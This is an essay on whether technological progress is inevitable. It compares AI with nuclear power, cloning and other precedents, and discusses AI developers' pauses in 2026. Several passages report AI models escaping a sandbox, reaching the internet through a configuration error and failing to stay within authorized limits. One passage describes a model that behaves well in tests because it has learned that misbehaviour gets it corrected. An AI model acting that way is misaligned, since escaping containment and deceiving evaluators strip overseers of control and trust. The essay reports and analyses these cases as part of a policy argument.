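Scientists seem to have the most influence when a field is young. A small community kept geoengineering off the agenda for decades, until one prestigious chemist ended the taboo. AI is far past that stage, with a large literature and many thousands of people who have built careers on it. Maas adds that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to build, earned nothing before it was finished and belonged to a single institution. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI. AI development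 is also harder to detect. AI Impacts observes that a half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognize, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

People can change some of these conditions. Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute until governments and investors paid for solar and wind power before they were competitive. He thinks companies could do the same for AI that assists workers, so that fewer people would need AI that replaces workers. This hope is reasonable, but the analogy is imperfect because a solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant, while an employer who wants to stop paying wages will not accept a better tool for employees as a substitute for AI that replaces them.

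### Could the claim ever fail?

Drago thinks the founders' claim about overwhelming advantages is unfalsifiable too. If people held a technology back, the founders can say afterwards that its advantages must not have been overwhelming. He notes that they first made a broader claim about inventions in general, then retreated to this one.

This is only partly fair. The founders' reason for discounting cloning does not depend on the outcome, since anyone could have said in 1997 that children take a long time to grow up. But they never say how soon an advantage must come to count as quick, or how large it must be to count as overwhelming. They also argue that one human generation is too short to tell us much about cloning. Without fixed thresholds, they could dismiss any counterexample by adjusting the size of the advantage and the waiting time.

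A testable version of the claim that technological progress is inevitable would need numbers. For example, if a company or government could gain at least ten times its costs within five years, and no substitute would give it even half as much, then someone will develop the technology within twenty years of its becoming feasible. The figures are arbitrary, but people could agree on them before testing the rule. To test it on past cases without hindsight, historians could give a panel only documents written before each decision and ask it to estimate the likely gains.

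Few of the cases above would qualify. On AI Impacts' figures, a large country's net gain from geoengineering is roughly one to ten times the direct cost, so geoengineering would meet the threshold only on the most favourable estimate. Cloning is too slow, and challenge trials had a substitute. Nuclear weapons would probably qualify. They support the rule, because the United States built them within seven years of the discovery of fission.

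The result changes if the rule says that *most* of those able to develop the technology will do so. Sweden, West Germany, Japan and many others then count against the rule, unless the panel decides that American protection was worth at least half as much as a bomb. Mechanize needs only the weaker rule to claim that full automation will arrive somewhere, but it needs the stronger one to claim that every country must join in, and the history of nuclear weapons supports the stronger rule much less.

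### AI companies slow down in 2026

AI comes close to meeting the founders' conditions, because companies expect to make a lot of money from it soon and nothing else is as general. It is also an unfinished test, since nobody knows yet whether societies will hold it back.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dafoe's theory predicts this kind of competitive pressure.

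By August, however, companies were slowing down without a pledge. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused training work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September another research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. They found unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October after a pause that OpenAI put at 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

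OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Withholding a finished product is a bigger sacrifice than starting a training run late, but OpenAI gave up only one version of a technology it continues to develop.

Anthropic's delay is different because no accident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. But these measures are experiments rather than permanent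 commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued.

None of this amounts to giving the technology up, and the companies do not claim that it does. Mechanize's founders also allow for delays. In January, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he says that would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states. But he has not treated every step as inevitable. In June, his company, Anthropic, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement,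 in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, "is not inevitable".

OpenAI has come closer to talking about giving up a technology. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control of the future. But Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, points out that the same essay calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The promise will mean little until OpenAI says what evidence would lead it to stop.

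A delayed technology can still end up abandoned without anyone deciding to abandon it. In 1997 an American bioethics commission recommended a ban on human cloning that would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed the ban, and almost thirty years later nobody is known to have cloned a child. Geoengineering has been delayed even longer without a worldwide ban. In both cases, though, the people involved lost very little by waiting another year. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and its rivals are only months behind.

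Developers would give up less by slowing down if they all did it together. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, which should make an agreement easier to reach and enforce than one among thousands of software developers. The usual objection is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone without losing its lead, because Chinese developers would then have less to learn from. The estimate is speculative, and a single American company that slowed down alone could still fall behind, since its closest competitors are also American.

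Amodei therefore wants the law to bind all of them. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he has asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of dangerous models, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that even its safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

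President Donald Trump has taken the opposite side. In September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press and CBS News reported. Democrats then won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. Anthropic has to decide sooner than Congress, because its delay runs until January 2027. Amodei says he may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security. If a rival has started training a stronger model by then, an extension would mean giving up much more than the company did through any act of restraint in 2026.

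## What nuclear power shows, and what it does not show about AI

In February 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot told a newspaper reporter that it loved him, and some critics wanted companies to withdraw such systems until they were safe. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, replied in *Should GPT exist?* with a comparison to nuclear power. He recalls that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and felt sure they were right. He argues that their certainty was "as misplaced as it's possible to be", because they burdened the industry with bureaucracy and higher costs, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and so helped to cause the climate crisis.

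This makes Aaronson distrust any detailed story about how AI will turn out, good or bad. He allows that the nuclear story could take another turn too, since global warming might turn out to have held off an ice age. He doesn't dismiss the idea that AI could kill everyone. He says his "Faust parameter", the largest chance of an existential catastrophe he would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 2 per cent.

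A bolder version of the argument is that people who want to restrict AI will probably do more harm than good, because the opponents of nuclear power did. Both versions depend on the historical claims that opponents were a main reason countries stopped building reactors, that fossil fuels took the reactors' place, and that those fuels did more damage than the reactors would have. The evidence is strongest on the damage from fossil fuels and weakest on the role of the opponents.

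### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and none after 1978. Orders had already stopped before the accident from which many people date the industry's decline. That accident happened on 28 March 1979, when part of the core melted in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman, who study energy costs, found from the records that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and more than half of all the reactors they ever ordered. About 40 per cent of the cancellations came before 1979.

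Koomey and Hultman put much of the blame on slower growth in demand. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, a rate at which it doubles every ten years. After the oil shocks, growth fell to around 3 per cent, a rate at which doubling takes about 23 years. A utility that had ordered a reactor in 1972 to meet demand in 1982 could find that it no longer needed one. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. That margin reached 35 per cent in 1975 and stayed at 30 per cent or more until at least 1984.

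Borrowing also became very expensive, with interest rates peaking at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. The industry had managed its expansion badly too. Companies settled on light-water reactors, which the Navy had first developed for submarines, then rushed to build larger ones before they had learned much from the small ones. They began construction on many plants with as little as 10 per cent of the design finished. After Congress opened the electricity market to independent generators in 1978, investors had to bear more of the risk that a plant would be late or over budget. Previously, customers had paid for delays and overruns through their bills.

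Ted Nordhaus, a founder of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, thinks this account puts too little blame on regulators. The institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* describes two jumps in cost, each after a change in the rules. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that reactor licensing had to comply fully with the new National Environmental Policy Act. Licensing stopped for about two years while officials rewrote their standards. Reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer on average and cost about 25 per cent more.

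After Three Mile Island, regulators froze licensing again and imposed hundreds of new requirements, including on half-finished plants. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. The median reactor completed after the accident cost 2.8 times as much as those completed before it and took 2.2 times as long to build.

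Those last figures exaggerate the accident's effect because they group reactors by completion date. Of two plants begun in 1972, a well-managed one finished in six years would count as "before" the accident and a badly managed one finished in ten would count as "after", even if the accident affected neither. Still, rebuilding safety systems in half-finished plants was probably expensive.

Koomey and Hultman's best evidence, the cancellations before 1979, also has a gap. Three Mile Island could not have caused them, but many came after Calvert Cliffs, so earlier regulation may have caused some. Slower growth in demand does not explain everything either. Between 1973 and 1990, American coal plants nearly doubled their output, from about 850 to 1,600 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours). Utilities needed more electricity, and they got most of the increase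 from coal. Nuclear output also grew, from about 80 to nearly 580 TWh, as companies finished plants they had ordered earlier.

It is harder to say how much of the regulation activists caused. Local opponents brought the Calvert Cliffs case. In 1964 protesters also helped stop a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, though their objection was reasonable because the site was next to the San Andreas fault. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists deliberately used safety rules to make reactors unaffordable or whether regulators had no reason to care about getting plants built. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* argues that public anxiety mattered less than bad economics and poor regulation.

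So Aaronson is right that opponents helped make reactors more expensive, but he overstates their effect. Many of the cancelled plants would probably not have been built even without opposition, at least while borrowing cost 20 per cent a year and the country had more power stations than it needed.

### What the cost studies found

Most studies of reactor costs use the *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. This makes designs easier to compare but leaves out the interest that delay adds. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a reactor in equal yearly amounts and borrows all of it at 10 per cent. If construction takes five years, the company owes about $6.1 billion at the end. If construction takes fifteen years, the company owes about $10.6 billion, although the overnight cost is the same.

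*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) calculates the cost of electricity as it left each of 99 American reactors. It concludes that anyone who forecasts costs far from the historical median needs to justify the difference.

Construction costs rose even in France, where nuclear building seemed to have gone well. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government ordered reactors in large batches from one supplier, for one state-owned utility, under stable rules. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, estimated that each unit of capacity in the reactors that came into service after 1990 cost about three and a half times as much as in those of 1974. Escobar Rangel and Leveque later used data from France's public auditor and found a smaller rise. They concluded that larger designs had cost more, but that builders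 got better at repeating the same design.

Earlier studies had covered about a quarter of the world's reactors, nearly all of them American or French. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs had risen steeply in the United States, risen less elsewhere, and fallen in South Korea. They argued that nothing in the technology itself makes it more expensive over time.

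Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, attacked almost every part of this. They objected to leaving out interest, since long construction is one of the main financial risks of a reactor. They said that the French auditor had wrongly excluded €10 billion of engineering and other costs. They argued that the early American reactors whose costs had fallen were small demonstration plants and plants sold at bargain fixed prices, and so were a poor guide to the costs of large modern ones. They added that South Korea was the only country where costs had fallen in the modern period, and that its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused actual costs with cost overruns, among other things.

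The critics are right about the main pattern, since costs rose in nearly every country with good data. It is also hard to blame American activists for the whole increase, because costs rose in France too, which had much weaker opposition and no accident like Three Mile Island. Nordhaus would say that French safety demands also rose. The latest French design has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and it needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per unit of capacity as any earlier commercial reactor.

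The most detailed American study took a single design apart. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, first looked at 107 plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers usually assume the opposite. Their models predict that the cost of a plant varies with cumulative capacity *x* as

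cost ∝ *x*^(−*b*)

where *b* is positive, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), which is less than 1. American experience multiplied it by about 2.15. Nor was the problem just that companies kept changing designs. In three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and followed each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect expenses, such as engineering offices, supervisors and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase in cost. The records they used attribute this to new safety rules, owners' reactions to those rules, crews redoing work after designs changed, and low morale. The large share of indirect expenses is therefore not proof of poor management. For example, the wages of a supervisor who waits a month for a revised drawing are an indirect cost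 whether a regulator or a careless engineer caused the revision. They also found that safety rules explained only part of a more than twofold rise in the cost of containment buildings up to 2017, and that workers on recent projects were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had assumed.

### What giving up reactors cost in lives

Nuclear power is much safer than fossil fuels, per unit of electricity. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, has combined estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution:

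| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Natural gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Most of the deaths in the nuclear figure came from evacuating the area around Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami caused three meltdowns in 2011. The figure includes only a few hundred deaths from the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. A report for the Greens in the European Parliament estimated that Chernobyl would eventually cause 30,000 to 60,000 cancer deaths. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 TWh, so even 60,000 extra deaths would raise the nuclear rate only to about 0.6 deaths per TWh, a fifth of the rate for gas.

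Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists then at NASA, used such rates in 2013 to estimate that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, nearly all of them coal, would otherwise have generated the reactors' electricity. The total depends heavily on that assumption. It would have been about a tenth as large if gas had replaced the reactors, and without reactors people might also have built more dams or used less electricity. The estimate is good evidence that nuclear power saved lives, but it covers only the reactors that countries built, so it doesn't measure how many people died because opponents stopped others.

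AI Impacts considers a scenario in which better American regulation had made reactors cheap enough to replace a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 TWh a year. Replacing coal would have prevented about 20,000 deaths a year, but replacing gas would have prevented only about 2,000. The scenario depends on American builders matching South Korean costs, which nobody has audited. The death rate for coal also changes over time. In 2023 Lucas Henneman and colleagues attributed more than 43,000 deaths a year among older Americans to soot from coal plants between 1999 and 2007, but only about 1,600 in 2020, after utilities had closed many plants and fitted filters to others. The rate fell from about 22 deaths per TWh to about 2.

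Whether a country loses by giving up reactors therefore depends on what it burns instead. AI Impacts quotes US costs of $129–198 per megawatt-hour for new nuclear plants and $44–73 for gas. Charging the gas plant $51 for each ton of carbon dioxide and $10 million for each death adds about $55 per megawatt-hour, slightly less than the $56 gap between the most expensive gas and the cheapest nuclear power. The same charges would add about $290 to the cost of coal, which ranges from $65 to $159. On these figures, a new American reactor costs much less than a dirty coal plant but more than a gas plant. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reaches a similar result by a different method, estimating that new reactors would need a carbon tax of over $200 a ton to compete with the most efficient gas plants. Supporters of nuclear power can reply that reactors cost so much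 only because of the regulations in dispute.

Germany offers a cleaner test, because it closed working reactors whose construction was already paid for. Angela Merkel's government decided to close them within months of the Fukushima accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on German power plants to estimate how much each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the closures up to 2017 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. According to AI Impacts' report of their results, the closures also added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, while the benefits from less waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion.

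The comparison assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power whether or not it kept its reactors. This is debatable, because the phase-out grew out of the same green movement that pushed through the subsidies for renewables. If the closures made people build wind farms sooner, they did less harm than the comparison suggests. But Germany could also have built the wind farms and closed coal plants first, and it's hard to see what it gained by closing the reactors first instead.

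After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors, utilities imported fuel to replace them, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied how deaths in very cold weather changed with electricity prices in 21 large cities. They estimated that higher prices led people to cut their heating, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28 per cent of the population, so if people elsewhere reacted the same way, the national total was about 4,600. Officials have linked roughly half that many deaths to the evacuation and attributed one to radiation.

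The study compares what happened with a hypothetical Japan where electricity prices stayed down because the reactors kept running. Some closures for inspection were reasonable after an earthquake exposed a fault in how the country regulated reactors, and the study can't show how long they should have lasted. Fuel prices and public appeals to save electricity also changed at about the same time. Even so, the result is striking because news reports don't link deaths like these, such as an elderly woman's heart failure in an unheated flat, to nuclear policy.

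Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s could not have known all this. Climate science was young, and a commenter on Aaronson's post suggests that many activists expected fossil fuels to run out soon. But people already knew that coal smoke killed. London's 1952 smog had killed thousands in a few days. Anyone comparing reactors with coal, the likely alternative, could have foreseen at least some of the harm from building fewer reactors.

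### Nuclear power in 2026

Nuclear power provides about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, down from more than 17 per cent in the mid-1990s, although the world's reactors produced more in 2024 than in any earlier year. About half of the reactors under construction are in China. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Taiwan closed its last one in 2025, the same year Belgium repealed its phase-out law. Early in 2026 Tepco, the company that owns the wrecked Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at another plant in Japan, its first restart since the disaster.

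The United States has finished only two reactors that it began this century, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They were finished about seven years late and cost over $30 billion, compared with a first estimate of $14 billion. The Institute for Progress estimated that interest nearly doubled their cost. AI companies have still become some of the industry's most eager customers, because data centres need power at all hours. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, if its owner restarted it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that these plans could face public opposition again, because nearby towns gain little and carry the risk.

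Countries with access to the same nuclear physics made different choices, which matters for the argument about inevitability. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, following a plan that its government announced without a vote in parliament. Neighbouring Italy closed all four of its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and 94 per cent of voters rejected new ones in 2011. Barnett and colleagues set this case aside because the substitutes for reactors work "about as well for nearly as cheap". Substitutes did make reactors easier to give up, but coal was nearly as cheap only because its price left out the deaths it caused.

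### Five premises of the analogy

Suppose that opponents of nuclear power did do more harm than good. To conclude the same about people who want to slow AI, one needs at least some of these premises:

1. The worst accident with AI would be limited, as Chernobyl was.
2. People would notice a failure and recover from it.
3. Without AI, people would rely on something more harmful.
4. People can keep the peaceful uses of AI mostly separate from weapons.
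5. Fear of AI is as exaggerated as fear of reactors.

Chernobyl was close to the worst accident a power reactor can have, but it didn't threaten humanity. The explosion and radiation killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, about 350,000 people eventually had to leave their homes, and cancers will kill thousands more. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so that two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one. A single AI system, however, might be enough to kill everyone, so a good safety record up to then would be little comfort. We should not take that risk even if the odds of avoiding disaster are excellent.

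This is the analogy's biggest weakness, but it applies only if such a catastrophe is possible. Aaronson says that if AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy the world, it is like every other technology in important respects. The comparison with reactors works fairly well for fake news, cheating and rude chatbots, which many critics complained about in 2023.

Radioactivity is easy to detect. Two days after Chernobyl exploded, a worker at a Swedish power station more than a thousand kilometres away set off a radiation alarm, and the Soviet government had to admit that something had happened. Engineers then studied the accident and modified the other reactors of the same type, some of which ran for decades afterwards. AI failures have mostly been visible so far too. When an OpenAI model escaped from its closed environment in 2026, the company found out and paused training. But an AI system,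 unlike a faulty reactor, could behave well during tests because it has learned that bad behaviour gets it corrected. This kind of failure would be harder to detect, and nobody knows how likely it is, so it would be wrong to assume either that every failure will be visible or that the serious ones won't be.

Nuclear power differs from AI in its substitutes, and the difference supports the case for waiting. When Germany closed a reactor, its customers still needed the electricity, so a coal plant ran harder and people breathed more soot. If companies delay a more capable AI model, hospitals and laboratories can keep using the models they have, and the delay causes no new pollution. People lose whatever the better model would have added, perhaps a cancer drug three years sooner. That loss could be enormous, and the patients who die waiting are as hard to identify as the people in cold Japanese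 flats. But the loss can only be estimated by forecasting what AI can do, whereas estimates of the harm from coal are based on measurements.

The link to weapons is also the part of the nuclear story that the mortality studies leave out. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, so the activists' fear had some basis. Imagine that a much larger nuclear industry had raised the yearly chance of a war that killed 100 million people by one in 10,000. The expected loss would be

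100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 deaths a year,

half of what AI Impacts thinks the United States could have saved by replacing coal. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, which is a good reason for caution about sums that set it to zero. The concern was weaker in countries that already had the bomb. AI Impacts notes that it cannot explain why they turned against reactors.

Inspectors can at least tell the two uses of uranium apart, because making a bomb requires weapons-grade uranium or a plant to extract plutonium, and a power station needs neither. An AI model that can find flaws in a bank's software so the bank can fix them can also find them for a thief. Developers can restrict what the model will do for customers, but the model still has the ability. Early in 2023, Aaronson contrasted ChatGPT with nuclear weapons by saying that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody,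 which was reasonable at the time. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

The public overestimated how much harm a nuclear accident would do. In a study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The accident at Three Mile Island gave the two million people nearby an average radiation dose of about a sixth of a chest X-ray, according to figures Nordhaus cites, and long-term studies have found no detectable effect on their health.

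Although the public was too frightened of the consequences of a meltdown, the engineers were also wrong to be so confident that one wouldn't happen. A large American government study in 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A reactor at Three Mile Island melted down four years later, when American power reactors had run for roughly 500 years in total. By the study's estimate, the chance of a meltdown in that much operating time was about 2.5 per cent.

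Fear of AI differs from fear of nuclear power because so many of the people who build AI share it. The nuclear industry had a few defectors, including three General Electric engineers who joined the opposition, but hardly any of its leaders said that their product might wipe out humanity. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The estimates changed with the wording of the question, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting whether humanity will survive. Yet 5 per cent is more than twice Aaronson's Faust parameter, the highest risk he would accept for gains in knowledge alone. He might accept more for cures and wealth as well. A commenter told him that he could not reasonably put the risk below 30 per cent, in which case his own limit would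 oblige him to oppose building AI. The history of nuclear power cannot settle which of these estimates is right.

### Other precedents

Aaronson chose a technology whose critics look bad in hindsight. With other examples, the same style of argument gives a different answer.

American oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. Within two years, workers at plants making the additive had died of lead poisoning, and the physician Alice Hamilton was warning that it would harm the public too. Officials allowed it anyway. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, and the United Nations estimates that ending its use prevents more than a million early deaths a year. In this case the critics were right, and officials did great harm to public health by ignoring them.

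Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, had no comparable opponents at first, because they seemed harmless. Chemists took over 40 years, until 1974, to realize that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to limit them, and chemical companies found replacements. Few people now think the world gave up much. AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case of restraint, though it has not yet studied the case.

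Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, is the clearest case for delay. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it and kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. While the application was pending, doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world but very few in the United States. If Aaronson had begun with Kelsey, his readers might have concluded that regulators should act on their doubts.

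Choosing only disasters would be just as misleading, so it would be better to count all the serious warnings about new technologies and see how many were mistaken. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried something like this in 2013 for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 supposed false alarms and concluded that only four really were false, including the one that led the United States to rush vaccination against swine flu in 1976. A correct warning can still lead to a bad policy, however, so this result supports caution less than it seems to. Radiation does cause cancer, but closing German reactors was a bad policy because burning coal instead killed more people. A list of false alarms would not show that harm.

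The examples also differ in why people's decisions went wrong. With nuclear power they neglected the harm from the alternative, with lead they ignored early evidence, and with CFCs they had no evidence for decades. Decisions about AI could go wrong in any of these ways, perhaps in several at once, so it is hard to draw an answer from a single precedent.

Drug regulation may be the most useful comparison for people who have to write the rules. A reader commenting on *What we've learned so far from our Technological Temptations project*, AI Impacts' account of its case studies, points out that with both drugs and AI, regulators would want to control the research as well as the finished product. A product rule might forbid a company to sell a model that helps people commit crimes, while a research rule would forbid it to have such a model at any point in training unless it had also made the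 model safe. The commenter thinks that could be hard to define. A research rule would also have to take effect earlier than Kelsey acted, because OpenAI's model escaped before the company had released it, whereas thalidomide on a laboratory shelf could not hurt anyone while she waited for better data.

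## Whether "someone will build it anyway" justifies speeding up

People who work on a dangerous technology often say that someone else would build it if they refused. Sam Altman took the argument further in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later became public in a lawsuit. He thought people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He and Musk launched OpenAI that December.

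Altman's prediction that someone would build AI anyway was not enough to justify founding a company. The new company also has to improve something, such as when the technology arrives, how safe it is or who owns it, without doing a larger harm, such as making Google hurry. Mechanize's founders rely on changing the date. They say that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it, and they recommend hastening it because they expect the results to be good.

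### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers discussed an argument from inevitability for the opposite advice, to do nothing. Cicero explains it in *de Fato* (44 BC) with the case of a sick man. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to, a doctor cannot save him. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything is fated, but he still thought sick people should call doctors. According to Cicero, he distinguished simple outcomes, which will happen whatever anyone does, from outcomes that happen only together with something else. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with his wife, so it makes no sense to say that he will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with her. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor.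 The idle argument wrongly infers "he will recover whatever he does" from "he will recover". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* adds that "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can be true even of someone certain to seek treatment and live.

Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, points out that the day depends on what Socrates does, so a better example would be that Socrates will die at some time. The same correction applies to claims about technology. Perhaps nobody can stop machines from eventually replacing human labour, just as nobody could make Socrates immortal, but people might still be able to change when it happens.

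Carneades, a later sceptic, argued against Chrysippus that if earlier causes bind all events together, nothing is in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything can be fated. We can leave this dispute about free will open, because we need only Chrysippus's point that an act can be part of how an inevitable outcome comes about.

Engineers have to build automation, so if it is inevitable, that is because enough of them will agree to do the work. This gives Mechanize's founders a good answer to Drago, who says that people who believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone. Recruiting may be part of how the inevitable comes about, just as a patient who is sure to recover may still have to call the doctor. But the same reasoning weakens the claim of inevitability, because anything that changes engineers' minds, including a law or a competing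 job offer, could change the outcome.

The founders could reply that no single refusal matters because someone else will take the job. That is probably true of nearly every engineer, but it does not follow for all of them together. AI research would continue if any one of ten thousand people left, but it would stop, at least for some years, if they all did.

### What a replaceable worker changes

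The effect of someone's work is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) illustrates this with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken her job. If that person would have saved 95 of the patients, her choice saved five lives.

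Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, thinks even this is too simple, because the replacement has to come from somewhere. Suppose an engineer turns down a job at an AI company, which hires someone from a bank instead. The bank then hires someone from a games studio, and the studio leaves the post empty. The effect of the first engineer's decision is the sum of the changes at all three employers.

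The same reasoning shows how a firm could change the date of a technology without changing whether it arrives. Suppose full automation takes 10,000 person-years of research and 1,000 researchers are working on it, so they will finish in ten years. A new firm then adds 20 researchers. If none of them would otherwise have worked on automation, the job takes

10,000 / 1,020 = 9.80 years,

and automation arrives about ten weeks sooner. If half of them would have done the same work elsewhere, the firm has really added only ten people, and it brings the date forward by five weeks. Large fields also duplicate effort. If speed increased only with the square root of the number of researchers, the gain would fall to about two and a half weeks. The world would end up with the same machines in every case.

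On the middle estimate, the firm is responsible for automation arriving five weeks earlier. If automation cures diseases, the firm can take credit for saving the people who would have died in those five weeks, but not everyone the cures ever save. If safety researchers needed those five weeks and a disaster follows, the firm is also to blame for the disaster. It can't claim credit for the cures while excusing the dangers on the grounds that someone else would have created them. Drago accuses people who call technology inevitable of using the idea to escape blame. Barnett and colleagues don't make that excuse in their essay, and their position is consistent as long as they accept responsibility for both the good and the bad effects of automation arriving early.

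Even a short delay can matter a great deal to the people it affects. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of the physicist John Wheeler, who worked on the atomic bomb and whose brother died fighting near Florence in 1944. Wheeler regretted that they had not built the bomb sooner, since that would have saved his brother's life.

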